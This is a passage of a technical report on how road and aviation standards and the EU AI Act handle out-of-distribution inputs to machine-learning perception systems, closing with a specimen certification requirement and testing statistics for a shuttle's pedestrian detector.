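The entries for documents that ISO sells are based on ISO's previews and on the analyses by Putze and colleagues and by Hawkins. ISO/TS 5083 has no separate row because its annex on AI applies ISO/PAS 8800.

| Document | OOD definition | Metric | Test data | Confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | None | Hardware failure rates | None for OOD inputs | None for OOD inputs | For hardware only |
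| ISO 21448 | None; "triggering condition" is the closest term | Rate of hazardous behaviour, in an example | Scenarios with triggering conditions | In an example; the developer chooses the level | Developer sets it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None found; "input space" is the closest term | Typical machine-learning metrics, as information | Process for specifying and checking datasets | None found | Developer sets pass/fail criteria |
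| Hawkins's use case | None | mAP | Listed weather, light and sign conditions | None | mAP of at least 0.90 |
| UL 4600 | Left to the safety case | Indicators that the developer chooses | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | None |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | ODD only | None found for OOD inputs | Simulation, track and road tests | None found for OOD inputs | Competent and careful human driver |
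| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | ODD only | Deaths per hour, as an indication | Relevant scenarios | None for OOD inputs | One death per 10 million hours, as an indication |

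## What aviation standards and rules require

An aircraft maker gets more explicit instructions about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than a carmaker does. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for requirements on OOD detection and for tests with OOD inputs, but it leaves the performance levels largely to the applicant, the company seeking approval. Most of this guidance is not yet law, and for now EASA won't accept machine learning in the most critical functions, where a missed OOD input could do the most harm.

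### Full coverage from a single test

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, relies on traceability and structural coverage. Traceability links each piece of code to a requirement. Structural coverage is the share of the code that tests have run. If a landing program has an instruction that runs only below 200 feet, and no test goes below 200 feet, the coverage report shows that instruction as untested.

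Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither check works well for a neural network. The network computes every neuron for every input, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. A runway detector, for example, uses the same layers for clear and foggy images, so a test with one clear image would give complete coverage even if nobody had tested the detector in fog.

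Engineers can't trace requirements to individual weights because they can't interpret those weights. They can't identify which weights implement "find the runway in haze" or show that no others interfere with them. Much of the intended behaviour also comes from the training data rather than written requirements, so missing data has the same effect as a missing requirement. A substitute for structural coverage therefore has to measure how well the data cover the operational design domain (ODD).

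### Learning assurance and the component's own ODD

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The activities must also show that the model performs as required on new data. EASA lists them as numbered objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that EASA expects to accept. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them.

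The usual development process for aircraft systems is V-shaped, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so engineers call the result the W-shaped process. The W-shaped process applies to the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and outputs.

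Objective DA-03 requires an ODD for this constituent, in addition to the operational domain of the whole system. The constituent's ODD can include properties of the sensor, such as a camera's brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, which would let an applicant exclude impossible combinations such as a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet. Subject-matter experts should review the parameters, including those without a simple scale, such as weather.

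The constituent's ODD can be narrower than the system's domain. Suppose an aircraft is allowed to land in visibility down to 1 kilometre, but its runway detector is accurate enough only above 5 kilometres. The applicant may set the detector's limit at 5 kilometres. In 3-kilometre visibility, the aircraft may still land, but the pilots must not rely on the detector, so something has to measure visibility and warn them.

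### Metrics and generalisation bounds

Objective LM-02 requires the applicant to specify, before training, how it will measure the model's robustness and stability and what levels are acceptable. EASA says the applicant sets these levels, which generally depend on the use. The applicant must also state the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data. Under LM-05, the applicant records the training results, including the error curves and performance on the validation data.

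LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". If *G* is the difference between a model's error rates in development and in service, the applicant chooses a tolerance *ε* and a probability *δ* and shows that

*P*(*G* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*.

One bound that EASA gives as an example is

*G* < √((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex a pattern the type of model can fit. For a hypothetical model with *d* = 1,000,000, trained on a million images, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.83. A bound that allows the error rate to rise by 83 percentage points is useless. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3.5 billion images.

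EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. It suggests bounds that are based on a large separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for independent samples, about 740 test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate in service is within 0.05 of the rate in the test. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 18,400 images. Even 0.01 may be too loose for landing, because a detector with a 1% error rate in the test could have a 2% error rate in service.

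Both kinds of bound assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as inputs in development. Either kind can support a safety claim only if something checks that this assumption still holds, which is the main reason for EASA's provisions on OOD inputs.

### Monitoring inputs and testing with OOD cases

Objective DA-02 requires an applicant to write requirements for the constituent, including requirements to monitor the ODD, monitor performance, detect OOD inputs and record data. Listing the ODD and OOD inputs separately is useful because an input can be inside the written ODD and still be OOD, like the closed runway in the earlier example. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, a poster from the German Aerospace Center, Torens and Gupta (2025) interpret certification guidance as requiring supervision of the environment during operation, including a check that conditions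 match the training distribution.

DA-02 sets no miss rate or false-alarm rate. One applicant could write a requirement to detect OOD inputs with a permitted miss rate of 1%, another could permit 20%, and both would meet the objective to write a requirement. Their safety assessments would have to show whether those rates were good enough.

The guidance on representative data comes a little closer to a metric by describing a check, *D*, that should give a high probability for in-distribution datasets and a low one for OOD datasets. The check takes little effort to run because it needs no labels for the objects in the images, only knowledge of which datasets are in distribution. EASA lets the exact set-up vary with the use and the statistical significance required, so it does not fix what counts as "high" or "low" or which OOD datasets to use.

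Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. Its anticipated means of compliance includes difficult cases inside the ODD, such as snow and fog, as well as OOD and adversarial cases. Under IMP-10, the applicant repeats the robustness tests, including OOD cases, on the version of the model converted for the aircraft, because conversion can slightly change the model's outputs. But EASA doesn't specify the number or kind of OOD cases for these tests. An applicant could test a runway detector only on random noise, though a more careful one would include closed runways, motorways and taxiways.

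Under LM-16, the applicant should confirm that the performance tests cover all pairs of ODD parameters. If this means every pair of values, the invented set of 1,000 car trips described earlier would fail, because it had no trips in fog at night. A test set could also cover every pair but have only one image for many of them, which is too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

For safety-related uses, the test set must have no data points in common with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this rule would still allow leakage between neighbouring frames of one landing approach, so a metrics standard should require the applicant to keep all data from a given flight, or a given airport, in the same set.

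EASA treats the use of an approved function at another airport as a change of installation. The applicant must reconsider the ranges in the ODD, collect data for the differences, and check the generalisation bounds and robustness again. Because a new airport may have different runway markings, terrain and light, this rule makes the applicant look for a distribution shift before the first landing there. Many of the same objectives apply to models bought from a supplier. For example, if the supplier's documents don't support a generalisation bound, the applicant must provide one.

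### Visual traffic detection: an early worked case

EASA developed part of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. Their first project, which ended in 2020, produced the W-shaped process and used a landing guidance system as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. That project used a neural network that finds other aircraft in camera images, which EASA and Daedalean chose partly because it was as complex as the products they expected applicants to submit.

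The project treats OOD detection as part of the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues call a check that inputs fit the intended distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. For the traffic detector, they analysed runtime monitoring and OOD detection together with the software that tracks another aircraft from frame to frame, and assessed the hazards of the full system.

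It makes sense to analyse the tracker and the monitor together. If the network misses an aircraft in one frame out of ten and the misses are scattered, a tracker can fill the gaps. But if the aircraft is of an unfamiliar type and the network misses it in every frame, the tracker has nothing to follow, and only a monitor that examines the image itself could raise an alert.

The project helped EASA write its guidance, but it does not give later applicants an accepted method. Its disclaimer says that nothing in the project is binding advice or creates expectations about future certification.

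### From guidance to binding rules

EASA can make its guidance binding for a particular project through a special condition, which fills a gap in the existing specifications. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (EASA, 2022) is a special condition for small aeroplanes, written after applicants proposed systems with neural networks. Under it, applicants are to comply with every applicable objective in the main chapter of the concept paper's Issue 01. The gap EASA stated was in explainability and ethics, not OOD inputs, but the condition also applies the technical objectives.

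The UK Civil Aviation Authority put the same text on its consultation site under a UK cover page. The text still refers to Issue 01, from December 2021, which covers only AI that assists people, so an applicant working under it would have to find its OOD duties in an older document than an applicant using Issue 02. A search did not establish the outcome of the consultation.

The EU is also preparing general rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives the consultation period as three months, so it ran until about February 2026.

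The proposal contains a general framework. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply that framework to the rules for each area of aviation. But when EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it reported neither an outcome of the first consultation nor a second proposal. Rulemaking may well run into 2027, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places it in a phase from 2024 to 2027.

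EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper. The paper's objectives on OOD detection and OOD tests could therefore become part of the final rules or the accepted means of compliance, but it is unclear whether they will include numerical values.

In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The simplest fallback for OOD inputs in Issue 02 is to tell the pilot not to rely on the system, which doesn't work without a pilot.

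### ED-324/ARP6983: a process standard still in draft

EASA expects industry standards to supply some of the detail, including how to define the parameters of an ODD. It has been waiting for ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that a joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and SAE International has been preparing. DO-178C became a shared route to approval because both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it, and the committee hopes its standard will become one for machine learning.

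SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. By then, SAE's first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, EUROCAE had just opened a public consultation, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. The committee missed the June target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from June, still listed ED-324 as in development, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases, which could show applicants how to handle OOD inputs in practice, have a target of June 2027.

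The first issue of ED-324 will cover only models that developers train on labelled data and do not change in service. It will also go no higher than level C on aviation's scale of development assurance levels, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would have no effect on safety. EASA likewise won't at first accept machine-learning components that contain items at level A or B. A runway detector that an aircraft needed to land without a pilot would presumably be too critical for either.

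Little is public about how the draft handles OOD inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft has processes for requirements, data management, model design, validation and verification, much like EASA's. The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which suggests that applicants will need numerical criteria. Neither source gives a metric or a threshold for OOD detection.

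Fateh Kaakai, who co-chairs the committee, was the lead author of the earlier paper on data that fall inside a stated ODD only because the ODD is defined by too few parameters. EASA's guidance on defining an ODD also tells applicants to detect and manage such "novelties". The standard will probably address them, but this can't be confirmed until the text is published.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

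The FAA started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps to existing certification methods unless they are clearly insufficient. It starts with low-risk uses and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Early approvals will go only to learned AI. Where an existing method doesn't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a new one in an issue paper, which records how that applicant will show compliance.

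Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved as an issue paper covering several equipment standards. The function has assurance level D because it only advises the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues' favourable account of the project comes partly from Collins itself, since co-author Cofer works there.

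The adviser is an easy case for OOD handling. Its inputs are presumably a small set of numbers, such as weight, altitude and temperature, so a simple range check can reject many unfamiliar ones. The original algorithm can also supply a correct answer for almost any combination of inputs. EASA recognises this advantage and lets applicants test such replacement models entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. For a camera-based detector, no range check on pixels will identify a closed runway, and no older algorithm supplies the right answer. The Collins approval therefore shows that the FAA can approve a neural network, but it is a weak precedent for OOD detection in images.

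The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics (precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data) and show that the deployed system meets them. Applicants could use an OOD metrics standard to produce some of this evidence, because its metrics would also apply to the finished system.

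The FAA's definition of intended behaviour would need work before a test could be based on it. Under this definition, a model's output is intended if the input is inside the operational design domain (ODD) and unintended otherwise. If a runway detector's ODD ends at 3 nautical miles and it correctly finds a runway from 5, the output is unintended. If it finds a closed runway on a clear day, and the ODD doesn't exclude closed runways, the output is intended, although landing there could be disastrous. A test based on this definition would measure how a system handles ODD violations, but not out-of-distribution inputs inside the ODD.

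The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends going further than the roadmap and calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also assesses run-time assurance, which combines a runtime monitor with a fallback. The report was released in June 2026 but covers work done from September 2021 to September 2024.

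A company that wants to sell the same runway monitor in Europe and the United States might have to document the monitor's learning process for EASA and produce separate evidence about the finished product for the FAA, which could be expensive. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU agreement on accepting each other's findings.

### Tighter than road transport, but without thresholds

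The table compares EASA's concept paper with the road standards and rules from the previous section. The last column lists what an aviation applicant still has to decide and justify.

| Item | EASA's concept paper | Road vehicles | Left to the aviation applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Separate ODD for the machine-learning constituent, including sensor properties | ODD for the vehicle; "input space" for AI systems in ISO/PAS 8800 | Parameters and ranges |
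| OOD detection | Explicit requirement to specify it | No explicit requirement found | Miss rate and false-alarm rate |
| OOD tests | For the trained model and again for the version on the aircraft | No explicit requirement found | Kinds and number of cases |
| Test coverage | All pairs of ODD parameters | Developer justifies the dataset | How finely to divide each parameter |
| Performance on new data | Generalisation bound with a stated probability | None found | Tolerance and probability |
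| Computing time | Requirements include latency and worst-case execution time | None found for OOD monitors | Limits |
| Criticality | No components with level A or B items at first | Driverless cars allowed | Lower level, justified by the safety assessment |

The last row shows the largest practical difference. Road regulators are preparing to approve cars in which a network's mistake can kill someone and no driver can correct it, while aviation regulators are starting with functions that a pilot can ignore. Aviation's stricter rules on OOD inputs will therefore first apply where OOD errors matter least, and the early approvals will provide little evidence about the miss rate that a camera-based landing system would need.

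## Turning metrics into a certificate

Under the road and aviation rules, an applicant mostly chooses its own metrics and limits for OOD inputs, then must persuade an authority that they are good enough. With a published metrics standard, an outside body could check the system against criteria the applicant did not write.

### What a certificate adds to a test result

Suppose a laboratory finds that a car's monitor missed 2% of the unfamiliar objects in a test. To turn this measurement into a certificate, someone also has to supply:

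- a claim specific enough to be false, such as "version 3 of this monitor, with this camera, misses at most 1% of the listed kinds of object at speeds up to 20 m/s";
- a test method that another laboratory could repeat with a similar result;
- a tester who gains nothing from a pass;
- a pass mark, fixed before the test;
- rules on which later changes to the car end the certificate.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product meets set requirements. Depending on the law, the manufacturer may do this itself or must use an independent body. The certificate covers only the claim stated in it. Whether a car that misses 1% of out-of-distribution objects is safe enough is a matter for the safety case.

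### The case for fixed thresholds

Engineers disagree about how much of this a standard should fix. A performance standard would set the same metrics and pass mark for everyone. *WP1 State of the Art*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, reports that a UN focus group on AI for automated driving had a similar aim. It sought international agreement on a minimum performance threshold for AI that acts as the driver. The group closed in September 2022. Hodge, Paterson and Habli also call for a metrics standard, although they propose no thresholds.

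The best argument for fixed thresholds is that an assessor can refuse a product that misses them. A developer who chooses the metric, the test data and the limit can usually find a combination that the product passes, perhaps without meaning to. In the runway example, the same three alerts gave detection rates from 50% to 100%, depending on the definitions. Existing standards don't remove this freedom. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander write that ISO/PAS 8800 sets safety objectives but leaves open how developers should verify and quantify them. With a common threshold, a regulator could also tighten the requirement for every manufacturer after an accident by changing one number.

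However, a committee that sets a pass mark also decides which products can be sold, so its membership matters. The European Ombudsman describes a case in which the complainant had asked the European Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the committee drafting standards for the EU's AI law.

### The case for arguing each system separately

Process standards with a safety case, such as ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, let each developer choose the metrics and limits but require the developer to justify them. Guerin and colleagues believe that monitors can't realistically be evaluated independently of their application, which supports this approach. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case as the most widely used way to decide whether an autonomous system is acceptably safe, so they are not calling for metrics to replace it.

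The main argument for this approach is that the same miss rate can be harmless in one vehicle and deadly in another. The hypothetical car in the accident calculation could leave 1% of hazardous errors unhandled. Suppose a delivery robot makes such errors equally often but moves at walking pace, and its collisions mostly cause bruises. If regulators tolerate one collision per 5,000 hours, the robot can leave 20% unhandled. Holding both to a single limit would keep useful robots off the pavement or let dangerous cars onto the road.

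A fixed test also covers only the inputs its designers included. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander warn that precision and recall on a static dataset can hide local failures and give little information about OOD scenarios. In a safety case, the developer has to address every identified hazard, including those no test covers.

The weakness of a safety case is that its author wants approval. An assessor has to find the gaps in a long argument built on evidence the developer selected, and another assessor might reach a different verdict. Buyers also can't easily compare two safety cases.

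### Fixing the method and leaving the limits to the hazard analysis

A standard could instead fix the definitions, test methods and reporting, while each developer derives its own limits from a hazard analysis. SAE's driving metrics already let users set the thresholds, and EASA's guidance requires applicants to choose and justify their own levels. The French PRISSMA project planned its work in a similar order. In their work package, Régnier and colleagues were to estimate how critical each AI function is, write requirements that an audit or a test could show were met, and then work out what test facilities those requirements need.

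This looks like the most practical of the three approaches. The car and the delivery robot could have different limits, but both developers would have to count a miss the same way. After a few years, regulators would have comparable results they could use to set common limits for particular types of vehicle.

The weak point of this approach is the hazard analysis. If a developer assumes that its car encounters an OOD input every 1,000 hours when the true figure is 100, the permitted miss rate will be about ten times too high. A standard should therefore require developers to publish how they derived each limit along with the result. It could also set a few minimum requirements for all vehicles, such as that a monitor must do better than random rejection at the same rate.

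### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its strictest product rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

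Two paragraphs of Article 15 cover OOD inputs, although the article does not use the term. The first, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. It would apply to a stop sign covered in snow. The second, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including with inputs designed to cause a mistake. It would apply to a stop sign that a vandal has altered to fool the network.

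The article contains no numbers, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. A standard for OOD metrics would be one such method. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the article's legal terms against machine-learning research, partly to help those who will write the methods.

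The law that amended the Act on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. One reason stated in the law for the delay is that the technical standards were late.

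### Why cars, aircraft and robots come under other laws

Cars and aircraft will not have to comply with Article 15 directly, even in 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists the laws on vehicle type approval and civil aviation in Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them. These products already need approval under their own laws, and a second approval could produce conflicting decisions.

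The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to automated vehicles indirectly, through the Commission's detailed rules. Under Article 109, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when the rules cover AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended the same duty to more of the aviation rules. The duty is loose, and the Commission could satisfy it without setting any OOD metrics.

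The link is stronger for robots that count as machinery. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B, but under it the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law. These must ensure that the Act's relevant requirements "are reflected" and must apply by 2 August 2028. A warehouse robot may therefore face a binding robustness requirement before a car does.

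The amendment also lets EU countries allow road or flight tests of such products to check them against Articles 8 to 15. A country that allowed these tests could ask for OOD test results, which would give the authorities data they now lack.

### European standards for the Act

A law like the AI Act sets general requirements, and harmonised standards show how to meet them. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy and robustness.

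CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard for the Act in July. It is a process standard for quality management and is not specific to any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, the standard applies from 14 October 2026.

Work on robustness has barely started. The German standards body DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows a combined project on accuracy and robustness that began in May 2025. The committee has since split the two, and DIN now lists robustness as a separate standard, EN 18229-5, with a starting date of 4 August 2026, the same date as for accuracy. By comparison, the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the part on logging was already out for comment in May 2026.

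A robustness standard could still arrive before August 2028. EN 18286 took less than nine months from the start of its public enquiry to adoption. However, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards may skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments left for the next version. If a draft on robustness took this route and used "FPR95" without saying which class is positive, it could be published with that ambiguity even if a reviewer had pointed it out.

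The result may also be too general for a vehicle. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, describes the work as support for companies with Annex III systems, which include recruitment software and biometric identification. A document that covers both is unlikely to specify how many unfamiliar pedestrians a laboratory should include in its tests.

The delay matters most for products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. For high-risk AI, manufacturers keep this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (rules that the Commission can adopt instead) covering all the Act's requirements. If neither existed for robustness, the maker of a toy with high-risk AI would need an outside assessor.

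### Cross-sector documents on safety and robustness

ISO and IEC have written more general documents that any sector could use. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, is a technical report, so it gives information but can't impose requirements. Régnier and colleagues expected ISO's road-vehicle document on AI to build on it. The successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, will be stronger because its first part consists of requirements. However, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published on Portail Qualité by Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the series as under development in July.

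The already published ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes the second part as a methodology for choosing, applying and managing formal methods, which prove a property mathematically instead of testing it on samples. A developer could try to prove, for example, that a detector still finds the pedestrian in a given image at any brightness within 20% of the original. If the proof succeeded for 930 of 1,000 images, the developer could report 93%. This figure is testable, but it covers small changes to known images, and the developer chooses the property and the range. It would not show whether the detector finds a pedestrian wearing a costume that the training data lacked.

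| Document | Status | Testable OOD requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No; "appropriate level" only |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published | No; covers the organisation's processes |
| EN 18229-5, robustness | Project begun in August 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18281, evaluation of computer vision | In development | None public |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | No; information only |
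| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | In development | None public |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Published | Method for proving robustness; the user sets the property |

### A specimen requirement for a pedestrian detector

The table below is an illustration for a pedestrian detector in a driverless shuttle with a top speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h). No authority has adopted or proposed it, and all its numbers are invented. The last column shows whether developers could fill in each entry with current methods.

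| Entry | Specimen text | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Inside its ODD, the shuttle avoids a collision in at least 99% of declared OOD encounters in which the detector alone would fail. | Yes |
| Reference distribution | Training set 4.1, with a list of deleted images and the share of images inside the ODD. | Yes |
| ODD limit | Daylight, with visibility of at least 100 m. A separate sensor measures visibility, and the laboratory reports ODD violations separately. | Yes |
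| Shifts tested | (a) People with unfamiliar outlines, such as costumes; (b) people partly hidden by unfamiliar objects; (c) up to 20% of the lens covered; (d) low sun on a wet road. | Partly; no agreed list of shifts exists |
| Metrics | Share of detector failures that end in a collision, for each kind of shift; false stops per hour. | Yes |
| Limits | At most 1% for each kind; at most one false stop per ten hours. | Partly; encounter rates are uncertain |
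| Confidence | 95% for all four kinds together, from at most two collisions in 810 independent detector failures of each kind. 95% for false stops, from at most two in 63 hours. | Partly; mostly in simulation |
| Delay | The alert comes within 0.5 s of the moment a person is 20 m ahead, and the brakes take effect within another 0.25 s, in the worst case. | Yes, if the amount of computation is fixed |
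| Fallback | Brake at 4 m/s² to a standstill, then call a remote operator. | Yes |
| Undeclared kinds | Estimate their share of hazardous errors from fleet records. | No reliable method |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the detector, monitor, threshold, camera, brakes, fallback or ODD. | Partly; no agreed rule on how much to repeat |

The 1% limit comes from a hazard analysis. Suppose the shuttle meets a person of a declared kind once every 1,000 hours and its detector fails in 10% of these encounters. Without a monitor, the shuttle would hit someone every 10,000 hours. If the tolerable rate for such collisions is one per million hours, at most 1% of the detector's failures can end in a collision.

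The delay limit follows from the braking distance. Travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 12.5 m to stop. That leaves 7.5 m of the 20 m, or 0.75 seconds at that speed, for everything before the brakes take effect.

A test that allowed no collisions would need only 437 detector failures of each kind. But a shuttle with a true collision share of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would have just a 17% chance of passing for all four kinds. With 810 failures of each kind and two collisions allowed, the same shuttle would have an 82% chance of passing.

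The test is still very large, because the four kinds together require 3,240 detector failures. If the detector fails in one encounter in ten, the laboratory has to run about 32,400 encounters. It would have to run most of these in a simulator, and a smaller sample on a track to check that the simulated results are realistic.

### Sealed tests and repeated attempts

A laboratory that allows several attempts at a sealed test has to make each test larger. Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is exactly 1%, and it must detect all 299 objects in a test to pass. It has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt and, if the laboratory uses fresh objects each time, a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of the ten tests would need about 528 objects.

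Every report from the laboratory also reveals something about the sealed test set. If the laboratory returns the images that the monitor missed, the developer can train on them and pass the next test without any improvement on other objects. Reporting only the miss rate for each kind of object reveals less, but it also helps an honest developer less. One compromise is to release the missed images and remove them from the sealed set.

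For a general-purpose test, a developer may also add the published kinds of shift to its training data. This is good if it makes the monitor better at recognising costumes and dirty lenses. But it brings those inputs closer to the training distribution, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor will handle new kinds of shift. The laboratory should therefore include one or two unannounced kinds in the test and report those results separately.

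### Agreement between laboratories

Two laboratories that use different sealed sets will get different results for the same monitor, partly by chance. With a true miss rate of 2% and 300 independent encounters each, their results will differ by up to about 2.2 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. Results of 1% and 3% would therefore be compatible, but if the results were 1% and 6%, the laboratories would have to find out whether one had used harder objects, different lighting or a different definition of a miss.

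A two-stage trial would help to separate these causes. In the first stage, all laboratories could run the same fixed version of a monitor on the same recordings. Their miss rates should match, so any clear difference would point to a mistake in the procedure, such as counting frames instead of encounters. Timing should vary only if the hardware does. In the second stage, each laboratory would use its own sealed set, and the remaining differences would show how much the choice of test data matters. The certificate could then include this variation in its stated uncertainty.

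### Retesting after an update

Retraining can change a detection rate even when accuracy barely changes, so retraining either the detector or the monitor should trigger a new test of both together.

Smaller changes require less retesting. If a developer only lowers the alert threshold, misses can't increase, so the laboratory only has to repeat the test for false stops. Raising the threshold can't increase false stops, so the laboratory has to repeat the test for misses instead. New brakes require new fallback tests but not a new test of the monitor's alerts. A new camera requires new recordings because the old ones no longer represent the monitor's input.

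When the sensors are unchanged, the laboratory can replay the same encounters through the old and new versions, which makes it easier to detect a loss of performance. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 810 encounters and the new one misses 27. If these results came from separate tests, the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose the replay shows that the new version misses eight encounters the old one caught and catches only one the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would happen about 2% of the time. The laboratory would have good reason to investigate before renewing the certificate.

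Under the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A metrics standard could help make "significantly" measurable, for example by setting the largest fall in detection rate that an update may cause without a full retest.

The authority should also be able to end a certificate based on results from service. Hodge and colleagues say that an autonomous system must keep checking whether it meets its safety requirements and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. They also want developers to have an update strategy that sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem. Suppose the shuttle fleet records 100 detector failures of the declared kinds and five end in a collision. If the certified limit of 1% still held, the probability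 of five or more collisions would be only about 0.3%. The authority could then suspend the certificate without waiting for a new test.
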